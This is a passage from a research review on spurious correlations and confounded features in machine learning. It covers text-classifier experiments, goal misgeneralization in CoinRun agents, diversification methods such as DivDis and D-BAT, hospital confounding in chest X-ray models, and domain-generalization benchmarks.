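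Another way to help a weak feature is to add examples that break the correlation. For both kinds of classifier, the number of these counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. The share does matter in the earlier theory of pooled training, but that result is for unlimited data. Adding a whole third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, moved nearly every contest towards that feature, usually by 10 to 20. The classifier then handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases, but it consistently failed when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7. Most of the failures involved features such as lying.

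Examples of three of the four combinations still don't determine the rule. If Spanish code has the label X, while English prose and Spanish prose both have the label Y, then the rule for X could be "code" or "code in Spanish". These rules give different labels to English code, the combination left for the test, so only examples of all four combinations would show which one is correct.

When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that learned neither and gave the same label to almost every passage. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

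AI systems did most of the programming, and nobody reviewed the code closely. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. The main worry is the generated passages, which the researcher only spot-checked. In four other models, the ranking of features was nearly the same for probes (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99) and similar for fine-tuning (0.82 to 0.92). This makes it unlikely that the ranking is specific to one model, but flawed passages could have affected every model in the same way.

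### An agent that ignored the coin

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can face the same ambiguity about its goal. The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal.

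Success rates alone can hide this problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident on the way. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1% of levels with a moved coin. An agent that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.5%. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

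Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and adding more such levels helped further. The 2% gave agents only a small incentive to pursue the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5% of these levels, always getting it would raise the average success rate in training by at most 0.9 percentage points (2% of 44.5).

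Varying the coin's position slightly in every level can also be enough. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. This approach was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues began by always putting the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore depends on which features compete, as it did for text.

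The agent's preferences between features can be surprising. In a second maze, the target in training was a yellow line. When the agent was later given a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It had learned the colour more than the shape, although either would have identified the target in training.

Two parts of a single agent can learn different features from the same confounded training data. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic valued the spot just in front of the wall most. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to the wall.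 In training, both worked as well as seeking the coin.

These agents were small networks that learned everything from the game. A language model already represents coins, goals and instructions before reinforcement learning starts, so its inductive biases may be very different. The experiments testing which confounded feature a model uses suggest that naming the goal can help such a model, but they mainly concern classifiers.

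### Training predictors that disagree

If the training data support two rules, a learner can keep both and decide between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains one network with several output heads to do this. Each head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also receive unlabelled examples from the new environment, and a penalty pushes their predictions on these examples toward statistical independence. With Spanish code and English prose as training data, one head could become a language classifier and another a code classifier.

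Lee and colleagues train the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that reversed all of another head's answers on the new examples would still rely on the same feature. An optional second penalty keeps each head from giving the same answer to every new example.

With DivDis, someone then has to choose a head. They can do this by getting the true labels of the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. One English program with its correct label would be enough to choose between a language head and a code head. Labelling random examples also works but is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at which parts of an image each head uses, but they have to know which feature is the right one.

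Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two models trained separately, which tend to learn the same easy feature. DivDis with 4 labels from the new environment also did better than two other methods with 128. Once the network has learned both rules, choosing between them takes very little information.

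Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) present a similar method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. They train one model in the usual way, then train another to predict the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples. They prove that if two features both predict the label perfectly and the first model uses only one of them, the second will use only the other. The proof requires unlabelled examples that contain the feature combinations missing from training.

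The table shows their results on three fully confounded image tasks. In the first, each digit has its own colour. In the other two, a digit appears next to a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and the picture is the feature that stays valid in the test.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
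| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier task with only five digits, where ordinary training scored 27.1%. For the vehicles, the other unlabelled data showed subjects such as frogs and cats, and most of the gain disappeared. Pagliardini and colleagues report the better of the two models, which they choose by validation accuracy, so, as with DivDis, somebody must know enough about the new environment to choose.

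Both methods need some unlabelled examples for which the features predict different labels. If the unlabelled texts were also all Spanish code or English prose, the two rules would give the same answer every time. Too many conflicting examples can also be a problem. If the texts were all Spanish prose or English code, the language and code heads would always give opposite answers. These are as far from independent as identical answers, so DivDis would penalise the pair of heads it should find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms this in a simple simulation, where DivDis found the right rule when the features were unrelated in the unlabelled data, but not when their correlation was reversed. The performance of both methods also depended strongly on this correlation on image data.

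D-BAT rewards disagreement directly, so data in which the features always conflict should suit it. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness. If the unlabelled data are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can disagree with the first without learning a new feature. It can use the same feature and reverse its answers whenever an example looks unfamiliar.

These methods replace labelled counterexamples with unlabelled ones and a few labels. The replication of CoinRun used a related approach for its ACE agent, which kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. In one situation where the standard agent got stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. All of these methods need some examples from outside the confounded pattern. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a proposal for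 language models that learn from people's preferences, rules out the case where there are none by assuming that no combination of spurious features is perfectly correlated with any combination of the features that matter.

### Reinforcement learning in several environments

Training language-model agents in varied environments is an obvious way to break such correlations. In this research, an environment is usually a whole type of task, such as shopping on a website or solving a puzzle. Three studies from 2026 measure how the number and kind of training environments affect success rates on new tasks, but they don't test which features the agents learned. An agent might do better on a new task because it reasons more carefully or writes valid commands more often, even if it still relies on an unstable feature.

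In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments while keeping the number of problems the same. They trained one copy of a language model on 20,000 problems that all required writing a program. They trained another on 5,000 of these and 5,000 from each of three other environments, which required predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or finding an input that makes a test fail. The copy trained on four environments did better on mathematics, which neither copy's training problems included. On programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed with one attempt but more likely with ten.

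This is a fairer comparison than adding environments along with more data. But the extra environments also brought new kinds of problem, and any one of them might have caused the gain in mathematics. Predicting a program's output, for example, requires careful calculation. Training on 20,000 problems from each environment separately would show whether the mixture is better than the best single environment.

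*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines how the kind of training environment affects generalisation. Liu and colleagues trained agents in one of four environments and tested them in the others. Agents generalised best after training in environments that combined long descriptions of the current situation with tasks that took many steps. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for a simulated laboratory better than training in a realistic household did. With only four environments, many other differences between them could explain this pattern, and Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as indicative.

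They therefore added irrelevant text to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. For example, an agent in a household might read that a monitor was showing a shopping page. Success rates in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. One model trained on household tasks succeeded in 23.8% of shopping tasks when its training included the irrelevant text and 15.2% when it didn't. Before the household training, the same model had succeeded in 34.4%, so the added text reduced the drop in success but did not eliminate it. Irrelevant text may teach an agent to ignore details that don't affect the reward, which would also weaken its reliance on unstable features. The higher success rates could also come from better reading of long descriptions in general.

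*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to identifying a particular shortcut. Xi and colleagues trained two sizes of a language model in one of five environments. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but scores in the other environments rose by only about 3 points. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, the larger model's score on a shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

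Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. In BabyAI, choosing from the list and working out what is possible lead to the same actions, so the two strategies are fully confounded. The shopping task provides no list. This explanation is plausible, but the smaller model received the same training with the same lists, and its shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Either the two models learned different strategies or something else caused the drop. Xi and colleagues did not retrain the larger model without the lists. Removing the lists from some training episodes would test the explanation directly, much like moving the coin in a few levels of CoinRun.

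## Evidence from hospitals, surveys and benchmarks

Researchers who use data collected for other purposes can't choose how strongly an unstable feature correlates with the label, and they often don't know which features are unstable. In chest X-rays, one known unstable feature is the hospital, since each image carries traces of where it was taken and disease rates differ greatly between hospitals.

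### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling practices also differed, and the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

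AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The first figure is inflated, so the lower score in Indiana is weak evidence that the network failed there. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as networks trained on each place separately (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling therefore raised the combined score mainly because the network could tell the hospitals apart. In Indiana the pooled network did slightly better than the other two, which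 reached 0.756 and 0.725, so these results don't show that pooling did any harm there. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, however, too few for a precise comparison.

A second experiment comes closer to showing harm. Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every sample, and only the split of cases between the two sites varied. The third column below gives the calculated AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, which measures the strength of the confounding.

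| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two places | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the confounding grew stronger in either direction, the network did better on new images from the two training hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The gains at the training hospitals are large and clear. The losses in Indiana are less certain because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the first row. The first row also differs from the balanced sample in that only about 10 of its 1,000 pneumonia patients come from the NIH, so almost all the network's examples of the disease come from one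 hospital.

A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found the same in four public X-ray datasets. A network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image, so cropping out tokens and text would not hide the source.

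A single hospital can also contain more than one environment. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error from their X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Among patients X-rayed with portable machines, 41.1% of the inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients. Even a model trained and used in a single hospital could therefore use the department to help predict pneumonia.

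### How a second hospital can do harm

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients, and 30% of the patients at A are ill, compared with 2% at B. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The table compares a model that uses only the shadow with one that also recognises the hospital. Each model predicts illness when a patient in the pooled data with the same features, among those the model uses, is more likely than not to be ill.

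| Group | Patients | With a shadow | Accuracy from shadow | Accuracy from shadow and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 300 | 240 | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 700 | 70 | 90% | 90% |
| Ill, hospital B | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 980 | 98 | 90% | 100% |

At hospital A, 77% of patients with a shadow are ill, so the second model predicts illness for them. At hospital B, only 14% of such patients are ill, so it classifies everyone there as healthy. This raises overall accuracy from 88.4% to 92.5%, but the model misses every ill patient at hospital B. A model trained on hospital A alone would have found 80% of them.

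Unlike the scans in the earlier example, a hospital's traces are the same in every image from that hospital, so they predict nothing within it. They become predictive only when someone combines data from different hospitals.

The shadow also fails the definition of a stable feature, since the chance of illness given a shadow is 77% in one hospital and 14% in the other. Because the illness causes the shadow, ill patients have one equally often in both hospitals, and so do healthy patients. IRM compares average labels, so it would count the shadow as unstable. Making the disease rates equal solves this problem. If an analyst keeps all 20 ill patients from hospital B and only 47 of the 980 healthy ones, a shadow means a 77% chance of illness in both hospitals, and the hospital no longer predicts illness, but the analyst has to discard 933 images.

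Compton and colleagues measured how often the harm occurs. For each of nine findings, they trained one network on a single hospital's dataset and another on that dataset plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals and recorded each network's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from that hospital. When the total number of training images was held constant, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

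Some of these losses could have a simpler cause than the model recognising the hospital. If hospital B in the table supplied 5,000 patients instead of 1,000, only 36% of all patients with a shadow would be ill. Even a model that ignored the hospital would classify everyone as healthy, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Compton and colleagues found that adding a hospital with a relatively low disease rate tended to do the most damage, which both explanations predict. Many of their networks also misclassified most patients in some group. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 16%.

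A separate check gives better evidence that the networks used the hospital to make their predictions. Compton and colleagues divided patients into those whose hospital suggests the correct diagnosis, such as the ill at hospital A and the healthy at hospital B, and the rest. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, adding data from the second hospital raised accuracy for the first group and lowered it for the rest. A general reluctance to diagnose a rare disease would probably not produce this contrast, because each group contains both ill and healthy patients.

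The harm from adding a second dataset also depended on the disease. A second dataset nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but seldom with pneumonia, although the rates of both differ a lot between the datasets. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on cues about the hospital when the disease is easier to see. This fits the text experiments in which label noise made networks rely more on an inserted word.

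Balancing the disease rates improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the balanced pair of hospitals beat the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded so many images. Compton and colleagues didn't test combinations of more than two datasets, so their results don't show whether adding more hospitals would reduce the problem.

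### Text from several sources

Clinical notes have the same problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a site that deliberately collects notes about patients likely to abuse drugs, and later sends ordinary notes. A model that has learned to recognise the site's style will then overestimate drug abuse there. The paper calls this change in the relation between source and label "provenance shift".

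To study it, they resample existing texts from two sources. In every training and test set, half of the texts are positive and half come from each source, so neither a rarer label nor a rarer source can explain a loss of accuracy. They measure the tie between source and label by dividing the share of positive texts in the first source by the share in the second and taking the base-10 logarithm. In training this logarithm is −0.6, so about 20% of texts from the first source are positive and 80% from the second. In the test sets it ranges from −1 to 1, and at 0.6 the two training rates are reversed.

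Tan and colleagues tested whether stopping training at a better point would help. They measured networks' worst-group accuracy throughout pooled training, both with the original rates and with the reversed ones. Accuracy with the original rates was high early on. With the reversed rates, it rose slowly or even fell, and it stayed far below the accuracy with the original rates at every checkpoint (a saved state of the network). Even using the reversed test data to choose a checkpoint would not have produced a good one. Choosing a checkpoint can help only if the network is at some point both accurate and free of the shortcut. These results fit the analysis by Chen, Huang and colleagues, in which the unstable feature's weight grows faster from the start.

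For a fixed model, worst-group accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the test rates moved away from the training rates. The line explained 86% to 97% of the variation in three datasets. This is partly arithmetic, because resampling changes the number of, say, positive texts from the first source without changing how accurate the model is on them. The accuracy on all texts from one source is a weighted average that changes steadily with these numbers. The slope is still useful because it shows how much the model depends on the source, and a hospital could measure it before using the model.

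The table shows worst-group accuracy with the reversed rates for five of the methods they compared. CDANN trains a network so that, among texts with the same label, its internal features don't reveal the source. Upsampling repeats examples of the rarer combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards examples of the more common ones.

| Method | Drug abuse in notes | Death, from hospital notes | Hate speech | Average |
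|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| CDANN | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

IRM's gain is about the size of the variation between runs, perhaps partly because the method doesn't suit this problem. When 20% of texts in one source are positive and 80% in the other, even a perfectly relevant phrase can go with different average labels in the two sources, just as the shadow does. But CDANN imposes the condition that suits this kind of confounding, and on average it did no better than pooled training, so choosing the right condition was not enough, at least for this method.

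Balancing was more effective, but it requires a record of each text's source. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources and two labels, and with hundreds of sources, some of them rare, there may be too few examples to balance. They also trained with source and label correlated in only one direction, and they recommend testing both.

### Causal features in surveys and health records

Researchers knew which feature was misleading in the X-rays and notes, but an analyst working with a survey or a health record has to decide which of many columns to trust. One popular proposal is to keep only the causes of the label. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this proposal on 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has several environments, which they call domains.

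Models that used every available feature were always more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the training environments and in new ones. They also lost no more accuracy when moved to a new environment. Training methods built on causal ideas did no better than ordinary training on the causal features, and algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better. The findings held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

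They chose the causal features conservatively and put doubtful ones in a wider set of arguably causal features. Reddy and colleagues used the same sets for eight tabular datasets, and their averages show how much this choice matters. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy, and each column includes the features of the one before it.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
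|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, pooled | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, pooled | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the decision trees, the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained, and the clearly non-causal ones account for the other 0.3. The neural network and group DRO did slightly worse with the non-causal features than without them. Much of the advantage of using all the features may therefore come from restoring causes that the strict definition left out. On these averages, there is little sign that non-causal features, including effects of the label, do much good or harm in new environments.

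*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the features Nastl and Hardt classed as causal had an unstable relation to the label, while some non-causal features were stable. The original study hadn't checked stability before choosing features. On this reading, the results show that causes were not always stable in these data, but they are weaker evidence about how a model that uses only stable features would perform. This is little help to an analyst choosing columns, because the usual reason for preferring causes was that they would be stable.

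Hidden causes that shift between environments could explain both observations, since they make the relation between an observed cause and the label unstable and make non-causal proxies useful for prediction. To look for signs of such shifts, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the environment provides about the features, the label, the features given the label, and the label given the features. All four quantities were above zero in each of their eight datasets, which they interpreted as a sign of hidden confounding.

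The evidence is indirect, because all four quantities could also be positive if the label's causes had different effects in each state and there were no hidden confounder. The estimates of the last quantity are also implausible. The environment can provide at most 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no label, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so they can't be taken as measurements of how strong the confounding is. Reddy and colleagues also prompted the language model GPT-4o for possible confounders. Its answers included plausible ones, such as a state's economic policy, which could affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but nobody measured them.

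IRM did poorly in these experiments. With all features, it reached 64.9% in new environments, compared with 73.3% for a neural network with pooled training. The difference was larger in the training environments, at 71.2% against 83.6%, so IRM had mostly failed to learn the task in the first place. These figures are averages over five random choices of training settings, which disadvantages a method that needs careful tuning.

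### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate in new environments, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. This seems to suggest that misleading correlations are rarely a problem in practice, since relying on them would raise a model's accuracy on data like its training data and lower it in new environments.

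Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that breaks the misleading correlation. If cows stand on grass in the test photographs too, a model that relies on grass will do well, and the benchmark can't show how it would do with photographs of cows on a beach.

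A test set's average score can hide harmful examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models that were better by the ordinary measure did worse. They found such groups, and the largest covered more than half of a standard test set. Any large search would turn up some groups by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for groups this large whose examples have recognisable content in common.

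This criticism doesn't overturn what Nastl and Hardt found. Their environments differ in the ways that real states, hospitals and schools differ, so using all features is the better-supported choice for an analyst who expects similar differences. However, their data contain few effects of the label, which are the most dangerous features. According to Reddy and colleagues, the features cause the label in 11 of the 16 datasets, and in the other five, causes of the label far outnumber its effects. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which strong effects of the label are available and their relation to it may reverse.

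This criticism risks circularity. If only test sets on which pooled training fails count as proper tests, pooled training will fail every proper test by definition, and nobody will learn how often such shifts occur. Researchers would need a representative sample of the environments in which people use models to measure that, and no benchmark discussed here provides one.

A poor choice of test sets can explain why pooled training looks good on many benchmarks, but not why IRM, an invariance method, gained so little in the test by Tan and colleagues. They reversed the misleading correlation on purpose, so their test contains exactly the kind of shift that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for. Accuracy on the line did not hold there, as the critics would expect, although the comparison covered only five runs of pooled training per dataset. IRM still gained just 2 points on average.

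### Pooled training on standard benchmarks

The doubts about invariance methods go back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). The paper introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods meant to work in new environments, because earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. The first version compared nine methods on seven image datasets, and carefully implemented pooled training matched the best published results on all seven. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without data from the new environment. The way Grunenwald and colleagues chose IRM's penalty weight does not meet this condition.

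WILDS, a later collection of ten real-world datasets, includes satellite images and tissue samples. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises the WILDS results as showing that even methods that had done very well on artificial tasks still performed much worse in new environments. Natural shifts can therefore substantially reduce performance, and special training methods seldom reversed such losses on DomainBed's image datasets.

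Later results are similar. Office-Home, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains 65 kinds of household and office object in four styles: artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists average accuracies of 60.6% for pooled training and 58.0% for IRM, which is behind in all four styles. Some other methods do beat pooled training here by a small but consistent margin. CORAL, which makes the features' covariances similar across environments, averages 62.4%.

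However, Office-Home is a weak test of confounding because every style contains all 65 kinds of object. Knowing that an image is clip art helps a model predict the object much less than knowing that an X-ray came from Mount Sinai helps it predict pneumonia. Methods designed to discard a misleading feature therefore have little to discard, and the benchmark is hard mostly because a drawn chair looks different from a photographed one. Zuo and Wang also cite evidence that the best method often differs between benchmarks built around misleading correlations, and that it is sensible to choose the benchmark most like the problem at hand.

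### Adding source domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, varied the number of training environments, or source domains. They used Office-Home, PACS and Digits-DG, which each have four environments. PACS shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Digits-DG combines four sets of digit images with different fonts, colours and backgrounds. They trained ordinary networks on one, two or three environments and tested them on one they had left out. A fourth condition used six training environments, the three originals plus three artificial ones made by mixing the originals' visual styles in pairs.

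The outcome was the error in the new environment minus the average error in training. In most cases this gap shrank as the number of environments rose, in line with their theory, which contains a term that shrinks with the square root of that number. The two exceptions occurred when the new environment was the photographs in PACS, where the gap fluctuated without a clear trend, or the clip art in Office-Home, where the number of environments made little difference.

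Wang and colleagues suggest that photographs may be so similar to the training styles that one environment is enough, while clip art may be so different that adding environments still doesn't cover it. Both explanations are plausible, but they rely on opposite causes. Because Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the styles are, either explanation could be fitted to an exception after the fact.

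A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model. If a network finds three styles harder to fit than one, its training error rises and the gap shrinks, even when the error in the new environment stays the same. More environments also meant more images, unless the experimenters equalised the totals, which they don't report doing. For tests on the PACS photographs, training on the paintings alone provides 2,048 images, and adding the cartoons and sketches raises the total to 8,321. Going from three environments to six adds no new original images, so any benefit from that step comes from mixing styles.

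The theory also assumes that features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, so there are no unstable features to detect. The experiments are therefore evidence that training on several styles helps with another style, but they don't test whether more environments help a learner discard a misleading feature.

### What changes along with the number of environments

The hospital data show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the number of environments in observational data. When all the data come from one hospital, traces of that hospital can't predict disease. Adding a second hospital increases the number of environments and creates the confounding at the same time.

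The choice of second hospital changes several things at once. In the data of Compton and colleagues, MIMIC has 243,000 images and a pneumonia rate of 6.8%. Adding the NIH images, with a rate of 1.3%, makes pneumonia about five times as common in MIMIC as in the second source and lowers the overall rate to 5.1%. Adding PadChest instead, with a rate of 4.8%, makes it 1.4 times as common in MIMIC and lowers the overall rate to 6.2%. The NIH and PadChest images also differ in scanners, patients and labelling. If one pair produced a better model, nobody could tell from the result whether this was due to weaker confounding, the higher overall rate or something about the images.

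Spread is even harder to isolate. Unlike the scans in the earlier example, a hospital's traces have no relation to the label within one hospital, so an analyst has no such relation to compare between hospitals. To measure spread, an analyst needs a feature that varies within each environment, such as the type of scanner, and enough patients in each environment to estimate the feature's relation to the disease. Hospitals where that relation differs are also likely to differ in their average disease rates and in how often they use each scanner, so strength would probably change too.

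Zech and colleagues and Tan and colleagues solved part of the problem by resampling their data to change the link between source and label while holding the overall rate constant. Their evidence about the effect of that link's strength is therefore more convincing than a comparison of hospitals as they are. Both used only two training sources, but researchers could extend the technique with records from eight hospitals that each use two types of scanner. They could draw 20,000 patients from two, four or eight of the hospitals, keep the overall disease rate at 5%, and choose patients so that the link between scanner and disease has the same average and variance across hospitals each time. They could then test the trained models on data from other hospitals without resampling it.
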